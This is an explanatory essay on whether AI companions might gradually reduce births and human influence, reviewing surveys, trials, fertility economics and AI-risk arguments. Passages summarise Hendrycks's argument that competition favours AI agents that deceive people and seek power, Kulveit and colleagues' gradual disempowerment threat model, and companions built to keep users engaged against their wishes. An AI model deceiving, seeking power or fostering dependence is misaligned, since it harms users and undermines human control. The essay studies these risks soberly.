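# Could AI companions gradually reduce human numbers and influence without coercion?

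## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build apps such as Replika for this purpose, but a general assistant like ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it that way. In late 2025, a woman in western Japan named Yurina Noguchi exchanged vows with Klaus, an AI persona of a video game character, who appeared on her phone screen. Japanese law does not recognise such weddings, but the planner who organised this one arranges at least one a month with a virtual character, according to Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026).

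Some writers on AI risk think that companions of this kind, as they improve, could help reduce human numbers and influence without force or threats, because people would prefer them. A man who is happy with an AI partner stops looking for a human one. A couple who expect machines to keep them company and nurse them in old age see less reason to have a child. Employers and governments that can get work and advice from AI systems have less need to care what people want. In each case, someone chooses an AI system for a role that another person would otherwise have filled.

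### The claim in seven links

The story runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. AI companions satisfy needs that people used to meet for one another.
2. The time and affection that people give to AI companions come at the expense of human relationships.
3. Fewer relationships mean fewer births.
4. Cheap AI care weakens other reasons for having children, such as wanting support in old age.
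5. The fall in births is large, and it lasts.
6. People also lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.
7. This is a failure even though people chose it.

An AI companion can meet a need without displacing human contact. A widower who talks to a chatbot on evenings he would have spent alone loses no human contact, whereas a student who skips dinner with friends to talk to one loses some. The number of relationships also doesn't determine the number of births, since many couples never have children and some people raise children without a partner.

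The claim that companions reduce births by displacing relationships is therefore less certain than any single step in it. Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance to each of four statements: that companions satisfy the need, that they displace people, that births fall as a result, and that the fall is large and lasting. If each 70 per cent already assumes that the earlier statements hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such chain. Separately, AI care could reduce births even if every couple stayed together. It could also raise them, because parents with cheap help may want another child.

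Evidence about births and relationships cannot settle the last statement, because two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether it would be bad for humanity to shrink by choice.

### Fewer people and less influential people

Human numbers can fall without human influence falling. The UN's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) reports that the population had peaked before 2024 in 63 countries and areas, which hold 28 per cent of the world's people. Japan is one of them. Its voters still choose their government and its firms still need staff, and a labour shortage may even give the remaining workers more bargaining power.

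People can also lose influence without falling in number. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in them, with no sudden seizure of power. In one of its examples, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has little incentive to make sure they are represented. Those citizens might still be numerous and comfortable. The paper uses the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep a good deal of wealth but direct a shrinking share of economic activity.

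Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which any system, including an institution, satisfies what humans want. AI researchers usually apply the word only to AI systems. In the broader sense, an economy is aligned with coffee drinkers to the extent that people can reliably buy coffee. An AI companion is poorly aligned with its user if the user asks for help making friends and the companion keeps the conversation going until midnight instead. The broader sense matters here because every companion could do what its own user wants while the society around them changed in ways that few of its members would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

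### How demographers count births

The usual measure is the total fertility rate (TFR), which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, gave birth at a given year's rate for women of that age. Suppose that in one year, 8 in every 100 women of each age from 20 to 29 have a baby, 6 in every 100 of each age from 30 to 39 do, and no women of other ages do. The TFR is then 10 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.06 = 1.4.

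The replacement rate is the TFR at which each generation replaces itself without migration. It is about 2.1 where few children die, and higher where more do. It exceeds 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children. If 1,000 women have 2,100 babies, about 1,025 will be girls, and roughly 1,000 of those girls will survive through their childbearing years.

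The TFR can mislead when people change the timing of births. If every woman who had planned a baby for 2027 waited until 2028, the TFR for 2027 would be zero, although no one would end up with a smaller family. Cohort fertility avoids this problem by counting the children that women born in the same years have actually had. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng (2013), in *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world*, estimated completed family sizes for 37 developed countries and found an average of about 1.8 children in many places where the TFR had been 1.5.

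Delay does not explain everything, however. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where cohort fertility has fallen low, it has not rebounded afterwards. If AI companions led people to settle down three years later, the TFR would dip and might then recover. A lasting fall would require people to have fewer children over their lifetimes.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives the latest official figure for the world's total fertility rate (TFR), 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Some sources give 2.2 or 2.3 for the same period. The 2.2 comes from the UN's *World Fertility Report 2024*, which Università Cattolica (2025) summarised, and the 2.3 is 2.25 rounded up.

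Sources disagree on whether global fertility has already fallen below the replacement rate. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, described an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that it likely has as of this year. The UN's central projection puts this two decades away. Part of the difference arises because the two economists set the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 births per woman than 2.1, to allow for deaths in poor countries. They also point to recent data in which 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

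The exact year does not deserve much weight. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier dated the crossing to 2023, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024). The UN's estimate of 2.25 and the economists' threshold of 2.20 differ by 0.05 children per woman, and many countries do not register every birth.

AI companions had almost nothing to do with the fall in birth rates so far. By Geruso and Spears' account, the world's birth rate fell from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, and nearly all of that fall came before convincing chatbots existed. Two-thirds of people already live in countries where the rate is below two. Companions could still deepen the decline or hold back a recovery. Measuring either effect requires an estimate of how many births would have happened without them, which is much harder to establish than the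 fact that births are falling.

### Where the idea comes from

The chess player David Levy predicted in his 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots* that sex with robots would be routine by 2050. Kathleen Richardson of the Campaign Against Sex Robots objected in 2015 that Levy had modeled sex with robots on prostitution, in which buyers see sellers as things. She worried about how people would come to treat one another.

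The question became less hypothetical once chatbots could keep up a conversation. Sotala's *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (February 2023) discusses several anecdotes about people who had fallen for ChatGPT, Character.ai or Replika. One of them, lonely in a new city, talked to ChatGPT late into the night and felt heartbroken on reaching the hourly limit. Sotala, who disclosed working for a company that makes coaching chatbots, defended the romances. A commenter on the essay's forum copy expected that fewer people would look for human mates once chatbots were more intelligent and had live video and voice.

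In a longer reply on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who work on AI risk, the writer explicitly argued that AI partners would reduce births. Young men would stop looking for human partners, fewer people would end up in committed relationships, and the TFR would drop. The writer was about 75 per cent confident that unregulated AI partners would damage society about as much as social media has, and wanted them regulated quickly. Many commenters were hostile. Some argued that people can have children without being in love, and others that the state should not interfere.

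In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, included AI companions in an argument about catastrophic risk. Hendrycks mainly argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power. The passage on companions is part of a discussion of "value erosion", in which an AI system does what its users ask but still wears away something they value, and it does not require deceptive or power-seeking agents.

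Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI's helpfulness could leave people enfeebled, as in the film *WALL-E*, where humans have grown too weak to walk and rely on robots to bring them food. Milder examples from real life are people who barely know their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate". Hendrycks then describes how dependence might lead to a loss of control. Automated processes would make the world more complicated as people became less able to understand it, and rapid change would leave them so little time that they handed over important decisions too. Bad spelling is weak evidence for such a large conclusion, since people have often let a skill lapse once a tool made it unnecessary and still kept control of the tool.

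Hendrycks's example for companionship is Xiaoice, a Chinese AI service that he describes as essentially a digital girlfriend and whose valuation had passed $1 billion. China has over 25 million more single men than single women, which he traces to a traditional preference for boys, especially under the one-child policy. An AI partner can suit a man's interests and sense of humour, asks for no compromises and never starts an argument. Hendrycks accepts that many people could benefit, but he still sees reasons for alarm. Many people feel that something important would be lost if we no longer learned to understand another human being. People who depend on AI systems for their emotional needs will also tend to resist switching them off, even if the systems are becoming dangerous in other ways. Hendrycks adds that close relationships take practice, so people who turn to AI may become worse at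 dealing with the flaws and needs of others.

The passage contains nothing about births, and Xiaoice's customers are a poor example for anyone who wants to extend the argument to them. Where single men outnumber single women by 25 million, roughly that many men will go without a wife whether or not they use an AI companion. An AI girlfriend for one of these men does not replace a wife he would otherwise have had. The remark about switching systems off is more useful to the wider argument because it connects companionship directly to influence. People could become unwilling to turn off machines they had grown fond of even if their population was not shrinking.

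Kulveit and colleagues gave the question of influence its fullest treatment in January 2025. Companionship is a small part of their paper. It comes last in a list of roles in which machines may outcompete people, after economic labour, decision making and artistic creation, and the paper then concentrates on the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, but they describe a different mechanism from the forum writers of 2023. In their account, people lose influence first, and their numbers are at risk because people who cannot command resources may be unable to secure even the necessities of life. In the argument about AI partners, people have all the resources they need and choose to spend their lives with AI partners instead of other people.

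## Do AI companions replace human relationships?

### How many people use them?

Among US adults who use the internet, 27 per cent turn to AI systems such as ChatGPT for social, emotional or personal purposes, according to Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). The centre surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026. It found that 31 per cent considered the chatbot a friend, but 59 per cent would rather talk with friends or family. Eleven per cent preferred the AI, which works out at about 3 per cent of all US adults who use the internet.

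Regular use is much rarer than occasional use. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults in a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these users (68 per cent) went to general assistants, and 5 per cent used a product made for companionship. The odds of use fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were a little under half those of a 20-year-old. Teenagers use companions more than adults do. A national survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that about three-quarters of US teens have tried one and more than half use one at least a few times a month.

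Fewer people use AI for romance. The often-repeated figure that 19 per cent of US adults have chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner comes from *Counterfeit Connections*, a February 2025 report by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute. Two of the researchers, Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll, broke the figure down by age and sex in an article of the same name for the Institute for Family Studies. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports on regular use among 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and also cites a Gallup poll of young adults in general. The Irish figure below comes second-hand from *What's Love Got to Do With It* (2026) on the Blog of the APA.

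| Group | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US men aged 18–30 | Ever chatted with an AI romantic partner | 31% | Institute for Family Studies |
| US women aged 18–30 | Ever chatted with an AI romantic partner | 23% | Institute for Family Studies |
| US men over 30 | Ever chatted with an AI romantic partner | 15% | Institute for Family Studies |
| US women over 30 | Ever chatted with an AI romantic partner | 10% | Institute for Family Studies |
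| Adults in Ireland | Romantic relationship with a chatbot in the past year | Almost 10% | Blog of the APA |
| US adults aged 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% | Gallup, cited by Willoughby and colleagues |
| US adults aged 18–30 with a human partner | "Often" chat with an AI romantic companion | 15% | Willoughby and colleagues |

The 19 per cent is probably too high for the United States as a whole, because the researchers recruited an extra 1,000 young adults. Their results average about 27 per cent for people up to 30 and 12.5 per cent for older people, which combine to 19 per cent only if the younger group is about 45 per cent of the sample. That group is roughly a fifth of US adults, so the national figure would be 15 or 16 per cent. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* reports that Match.com and the Kinsey Institute found a similar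 rate, 16 per cent. Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance* gives a higher figure of 28 per cent, which deserves little weight. Vantage Point, a counselling practice, ran the poll on SurveyMonkey and asked people whether they had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI, which respondents could interpret in many ways.

The figures for regular use are also uncertain. The top answer on the four-point scale, "often", had no fixed frequency, although Willoughby and colleagues believe that it means at least once a month. The Elon survey suggests lower figures. Only 9 per cent of its AI companion users, or between 2 and 3 per cent of internet-using adults, had ever tried sexual chat or roleplay with an AI, whereas 7 per cent of the whole Wheatley sample used AI romantic companions for sexual purposes.

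### The dispute of 2023

Sotala and the LessWrong writer who expected AI partners to lower the birth rate disagreed about how often these partners would keep people from finding human ones.

The LessWrong writer imagined a man between 16 and 25 who has had little luck with dating. He tries an AI partner and falls in love with it, and people in love do not usually look for someone else. Years later he may want children, but by then leaving the AI would feel like a painful break-up, and he might never be as happy with anyone new. The writer accepted that some men would treat an AI partner more like pornography and carry on dating, but the birth rate would fall even if only a noticeable minority stopped.

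Sotala doubted that loneliness pushes people to find partners. Some people are so lonely that they have given up, and others seem desperate and put people off. If a chatbot eased the worst of their loneliness, they would have less to fear from rejection and might date more. Sotala quoted a man called Scott who believed that his AI girlfriend had kept his family together, because its support made him want to treat his wife the same way. Sotala also pointed out that few people stop dating because they have a pet, and that novelists have long had a kind of relationship with their characters while marrying and having children.

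The comparison with pets is weak because AI companions, unlike pets, can flirt and talk with people about their day, and they become less like pets as they improve. Sotala also compared emotional needs to hunger, because people who have eaten can think about other things, but people who have just eaten also don't look for food. Only evidence can settle whether relief from loneliness makes someone more or less likely to look for a partner.

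Commenters on LessWrong raised other objections. One saw no reason a person would have to leave an AI partner before starting a relationship with a human. Another thought a therapist might reasonably recommend an AI partner to someone whose disability or appearance left little chance of a human relationship. A third argued that people can have children without romance, and knew at least two pairs of friends who were raising children together.

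An example with invented numbers shows why these objections matter. Suppose 100 single men start using AI partners, and 70 would have stayed single for the next five years anyway, so the AI can keep at most 30 out of a relationship. If 6 of those 30 stop looking, while 2 of the 70 gain enough confidence to find someone, the net loss is 4 relationships per 100 users. Stories like Scott's and the young man's can therefore both be true but are little help in estimating the net effect.

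The total also includes people who never use a chatbot. The commenter on Sotala's forum post who expected fewer people to look for human mates added that this would shrink the dating pool. A woman with no interest in AI would find fewer men on a dating app if many had stopped logging in.

AI and human partners often coexist, which fits poorly with one part of the young man's story. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, 59 per cent were in a romantic relationship and 47 per cent were women. Among the young couples whom Willoughby and colleagues surveyed, married people were more likely than dating people to chat often with an AI romantic companion. AI and human partners may still compete for a person's time.

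### What the trials found

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a short time. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who knowingly talked to the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. Each drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), which psychologists usually call a small effect. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

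De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the results held with those people included. A bigger limitation is that the human conversations were text chats with another online worker the participant had never met. The chatbot did as well as a stranger, but the experiment didn't compare it with a friend. In a further experiment, people who talked to a companion every day for a week were consistently less lonely, though 23 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the control group.

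Trials that ran for three or four weeks found no lasting benefit. In the largest, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of Llama, Meta's AI model, to make it more or less friendly. At its friendliest, it joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. At its least friendly, it was cold and formal. About 2,000 people talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,500 had a single conversation and came back a month later.

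In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the friendly versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Users of the friendly versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. The trial found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks. Sotala had suspected that getting "addicted" to a chatbot was more like the infatuation at the start of a romance and would pass. Users of the friendly versions did become keener to seek AI companionship in future, even as their pleasure in the conversations faded.

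Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people either to chat with Replika, a real companion product, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships with family and friends. After one and two weeks, the Replika users had a stronger wish for company than the word-game players, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by the last day. This is slight evidence against the fear that a chatbot quickly satisfies people's wish for company. The users may not have wanted human company specifically, though, because the questions asked whether they wanted support, company or someone to talk to, but not whether it had to come from a person.

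The trial was also too small to rule out modest effects. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group, so it was likely to detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, about twice the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

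The most relevant trial on displacement is one that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, because it measured how much people socialised. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Over the month, loneliness and socialising with real people both fell by a tiny amount, with a regression coefficient of −0.02 for each. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes could have another cause, such as the holidays or the season.

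People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), even after Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so the longer chats may not have caused these differences. Someone whose friends were away that month, for example, might have chatted more because there was nobody to meet.

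The randomised comparisons produced mixed results. Voice users were slightly less lonely than text users with the same daily use, by 0.03 to 0.04, but the advantage disappeared among heavy users. People told to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial can therefore help compare types of chatbot, but it can't show whether using one is better than going without.

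### Time with other people over a year

Longer studies follow people who have chosen to use chatbots. Zhang and colleagues contacted their Character.AI users again after about a year, and 439 of the original 1,182 answered. Those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship, or told them more about themselves spent less time with other people in person. The standardised coefficients were between −0.14 and −0.17, and a correlation of that size would account for only 2 or 3 per cent of the differences in how much time users spent with people. In turn, users who saw less of other people had lower well-being.

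Zhang and colleagues read this as evidence of displacement, and it is the clearest sign of displacement in any of these studies. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that the heavy users' social lives had shrunk. Those users may have seen few people to begin with.

In the same study, single people were more likely to return for the second survey, so the rise in their share of participants from 41 to 52 per cent isn't good evidence of break-ups. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, only 3.6 per cent, or about 12 people, described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner. Another 108 people, about a quarter of those who returned, had stopped using chatbots, so many people's attachment to a companion lasts less than a year.

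*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa*, by the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), covers a broader group of people. They surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). They measured both loneliness and chatbot use repeatedly, so they could check which tended to come first.

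Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use later became lonelier. On a broader and steadier measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The second result suggests that isolation leads to chatbot use, while the first suggests that chatbot use may also worsen isolation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

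Relief and displacement could also happen together. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Psychology & Marketing* that linked emotionally responsive companions to both better mental health and weaker offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared in augmented reality, on screen in the user's own surroundings, than when it used text alone.

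### Higher expectations of human partners

Even a companion that takes up little of a user's time could affect relationships by changing what people expect from one another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that each kind of relationship has its own rules. A boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round, and people expect care from a spouse that they would not expect from a shopkeeper. When an AI system takes on one of these roles, people apply the role's rules to it, although it differs from a human in ways that matter. For example, it never gets tired and probably has no feelings that the user has to consider.

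Earp and colleagues warn that users could develop unrealistic expectations that might carry over into their relationships with people, but the researchers do not measure this effect. For example, someone who gets a patient reply from a companion at two in the morning every night may start to see a sleeping husband's silence as neglect. Companies can increase this risk by designing companions to keep users talking.

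In the interviews behind *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults who had had AI partners reported that the experience had raised their standards for future human relationships. This was useful for some, who had become better at communicating and knew more clearly what they wanted. Others had come to expect too much, or had less motivation to put effort into intimacy with a person. Interviews like these show that both outcomes occur, but not how often.

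Willoughby and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many users wish that their human partner behaved more like the AI. The figure is 50 per cent of AI companion users in their report's summary, but 60 per cent of frequent users in the main text. Among users in relationships, 68 per cent thought that the companion enhanced their human relationships, and 54 per cent said they used it to replace specific ones. These figures total 122 per cent, so at least a fifth of these users must have said both.

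The Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that regular users in the same survey were more satisfied with their human relationships than other people were. But they were 46 per cent less likely to be in a stable relationship and 40 per cent less likely to communicate well with their partner. Willoughby suggests that the AI soothes people's frustration and so weakens their wish to stay. It is just as possible that people in shaky relationships turn to AI because they are already thinking of leaving. The researchers questioned everyone only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which came first.

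### Why the dispute remains open

The first difficulty is that lonely people are more likely to choose an AI companion. Suppose that companions have no effect on loneliness, and that 20 out of 100 lonely people use one, compared with 10 out of 100 people who are not lonely. Two-thirds of users would then be lonely, compared with 47 per cent of non-users. A survey of these 200 people would show a link between companion use and loneliness, even though using a companion had made no one lonelier.

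Real surveys find the same pattern. Over half of the men in the Wheatley survey who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes reported high levels of loneliness, almost double the rate among other men. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Either result could arise because companions harm people or because unhappy people seek them out. Recruiting from online groups for AI companion users creates a different bias, towards committed users. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which recruited from such groups on Reddit, acknowledges this limit and draws no firm conclusion about whether companions displace human relationships.

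Random assignment solves that problem, but the longest of these trials lasted only four weeks, and participants typically chatted for five or ten minutes a day. The young man the LessWrong writer describes spends years with his AI partner. The chatbots have also changed. De Freitas and colleagues ran their 15-minute experiment in April 2023 with a version of GPT-3, which is several generations behind current models. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more inclined to act like a friend, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

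A trial could miss a small effect on dating that would matter a great deal over a decade. Suppose that 20 per cent of single people find a partner each year, and that AI companions reduce this to 15 per cent. After ten years, about 20 per cent of companion users would still not have found anyone, compared with 11 per cent of other people. A one-year trial would need about 900 single people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in yearly rates. If companions reduced the yearly rate only to 19 per cent, the trial would need nearly 25,000 in each group. Researchers would also have to persuade half the participants to avoid AI companions for the whole year.

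Even a trial of that size could miss the effect on people who don't use AI companions. Zhang and colleagues note that friends and family lose company when someone gives their attention to an AI instead. If companion users drop out of dating, people in the comparison group will also find it harder to meet someone. Both groups would then have fewer relationships, and the difference between them would understate the harm.

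Finally, most of the studies measure loneliness, which is not the same as being single, since many married people are lonely and many single people are not. The relief that De Freitas and colleagues found might give a shy man the confidence to ask someone out, as Sotala hoped, or make him comfortable enough to stay at home, as the LessWrong writer feared. His loneliness score would fall either way. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to record whether he went on dates, found a partner and stayed with them.

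### Marriage and births

None of the studies reviewed here measures an effect on marriage or births. Willoughby and colleagues came closest by asking about the stability of young couples' relationships, but they did not follow the couples to see who separated, married or had a child. Fang and colleagues measured socialising in general, which includes seeing one's parents as well as going on dates. The time that Zhang and colleagues' participants spent with other people could also have been with anyone. A user who gave up a weekly evening with friends would count towards displacement in either study, although this might not affect whether they ever had children.

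## Why are people having fewer children?

Research by economists and demographers on earlier declines in births is the best guide to how AI companions might affect birth rates, because companions would have to influence the same decisions, such as whether to settle down with someone and whether to have a child.

### Becker's model of parents' choices

Most economic work on the subject builds on Gary Becker's *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960), which treats the number of children as a choice that parents make within a limited budget. In later versions of the model, parents have limited time as well as limited money. Their budget constraint can be written as:

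c + (p + wt)n = wT + a

- n is the number of children.
- c is everything else the parents enjoy, in dollars. It includes free time, with each hour valued at the wage they could have earned.
- p is the money each child costs, and t is the number of hours each child takes.
- w is the hourly wage, and T is the number of hours the parents can divide between work, children and leisure.
- a is any income that does not come from work.

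The right-hand side is what economists call full income, which is what the parents would have if they worked every available hour. A child's full price is p + wt, because parents could have spent the hours they give to a child earning a wage or doing something else.

Suppose a couple have 100 hours a week between them, earn $20 an hour and have no other income, so their full income is $2,000 a week. If each child costs $200 and takes 15 hours a week, the full price of a child is $200 + $20 × 15 = $500, most of which is time. If their wage doubles to $40, they can afford more children because their full income doubles too, but the full price of each child rises to $800.

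These two effects pull in opposite directions, and in the simplest version of the model they cancel out. Becker's successors wanted to explain why richer families had usually had fewer children. Hannusch and Yum (2026), in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice*, do so by adding a fixed amount of consumption, c̄, that does not depend on the wage. In their version children cost only time, and the number that parents choose is:

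n = (1 − θ)φ(1 + c̄/w)

Here θ is the weight parents put on consumption rather than children, and φ is the number of children they could raise if they spent all their time on it. If (1 − θ)φ equals 2, parents choose 3 children when c̄ is half the wage, but only 2.2 once the wage has grown fivefold.

### How better leisure can lower births

Births can also fall when neither income nor the price of a child has changed. Suppose again that a couple earn $20 an hour, and that they get 1 point of satisfaction from each dollar of "everything else". A first child would add 900 points, a second 600 and a third 400. Each child takes away $500 of other things, worth 500 points, so the couple stop at two.

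Now suppose that better games, cheaper travel and more entertaining company make everything else 30 per cent more enjoyable. Each dollar spent on it then yields 1.3 points, so having a child means giving up 650 points, and a second child is no longer worth it.

| Children | Left for everything else | Total points before | Total points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 1 | $1,500 | 2,400 | 2,850 |
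| 2 | $1,000 | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| 3 | $500 | 2,400 | 2,550 |

The couple like children as much as before, but the opportunity cost of children, meaning everything that parents give up by having them, has risen. The couple are better off with one child now than they were with two.

The result depends on how quickly people tire of leisure. The example assumes that the last hour is as enjoyable as the first. Suppose instead that satisfaction from leisure is log(qc), where q is its quality and c is its quantity. Since log(qc) = log q + log c, improving the quality adds the same satisfaction however many children the couple have, so their choice doesn't change. If people tire of leisure even faster, improving it leads them to have more children, because they need less leisure to feel satisfied.

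In *Wide and Shallow*, a paper on smartphones and births, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) acknowledge the same problem in their model. Under the standard logarithmic assumptions, better phones would not change how much time people give to close relationships. The paper therefore assumes that a better phone makes each extra minute of free time more valuable. That is plausible for a phone with endless new videos, but it is an assumption about people's tastes, and the direction of the effect depends on it.

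### Kearney and Levine on shifting priorities

*Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) extends Becker's model to include the society each generation grows up in. Norms about work, parenting and the roles of men and women affect how much people want children, and young adults also have more ways to spend their lives. In the worked example, a change in norms would lower the 900, 600 and 400 points that children add, while new ways to live would raise the value of everything else. Kearney and Levine call the combined result "shifting priorities".

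The share of women who are childless at 30 has reached close to 50 per cent or more in the youngest cohorts of every country that the economists Kearney and Levine studied, according to NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025), a summary of their paper. Some of these women will have children later. But in the United States each recent cohort is further behind earlier ones at the same age, and Kearney and Levine find it hard to imagine that the youngest will catch up. They also report, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility Decline Is Broad Based Across Education Levels*, that the declines are similar among women with and without a four-year degree, so the cause is unlikely to be something that affects only graduates or only poorer women.

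Costs seem to explain little of the decline. Kearney, Levine and Pardue (2022) concluded that the Great Recession contributed to the fall in US births after 2007, but found no other economic, policy or social change that explained much of it. They also found no link across US states between birth rates and changes in childcare prices or rents, according to N-IUSSP's *Changing attitudes may explain the decline in US birth rates since 2007*.

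Policies that make children cheaper have had modest effects. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, review the evidence:

- Giving American households with women of childbearing age $8,500, about a tenth of the median income, might raise the TFR from 1.62 to 1.69 at most. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Spending another $280 billion on childcare and early education would raise the TFR only to about 1.64.
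- Expansions of paid parental leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria had no effect on the number of children women eventually had.

Housing is a partial exception. When US house prices rose by $10,000 in the 2000s, births rose by 5 per cent among homeowners and fell by 2.4 per cent among non-owners. In Brazil, people who won access to housing credit through a lottery in their twenties ended up with more children than those who won it in their thirties. A secure home may therefore matter more than cheap housing, and it seems to matter most when people are young enough to plan around it.

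Kearney and Levine do not explain why priorities shifted. They discuss four possible causes: parents spending more time on each child, the influence of friends and colleagues, the media, and the decline of religion. They do not say how much each contributed to the fall in births. Economists usually distrust explanations based on changing tastes, because a change in tastes can account for almost anything. *The economics of fertility in high-income countries* (2025), an economist's blog post on their paper, points out that Kearney and Levine acknowledge this.

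Some of their evidence for the shift is also weak. They cite a 2023 Pew poll in which 71 per cent of US adults said that an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, and only 26 per cent said the same of having children. A single poll can't show that priorities have changed. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares attitudes over a decade. It found that fewer people now believe that men or women need children for a fulfilled life, and that this change contributed more than any other to the fall in the number of children people intend to have.

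The usual tests may also miss slow changes. Economists often compare births shortly before and after a new policy. But a policy may change an 18-year-old's plans for the next 20 years without leading her to have a baby any sooner, while a woman of 33 may already have settled on a career and a partner. A study of births in the first few years after AI companions became popular would have the same weakness.

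### Work, competition and uncertainty

Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023) argue in *The economics of fertility* that births in rich countries now depend mainly on how easily women can combine a career with a family. Among these countries, births used to be lowest where the most women worked, as economists expected, but the pattern has since reversed. Doepke and colleagues name four things that help mothers to work and have larger families: public childcare and similar policies, fathers who do more of the care, social approval of working mothers, and flexible jobs. In countries where fathers do little childcare, couples disagree more often about having another child, and births are lower.

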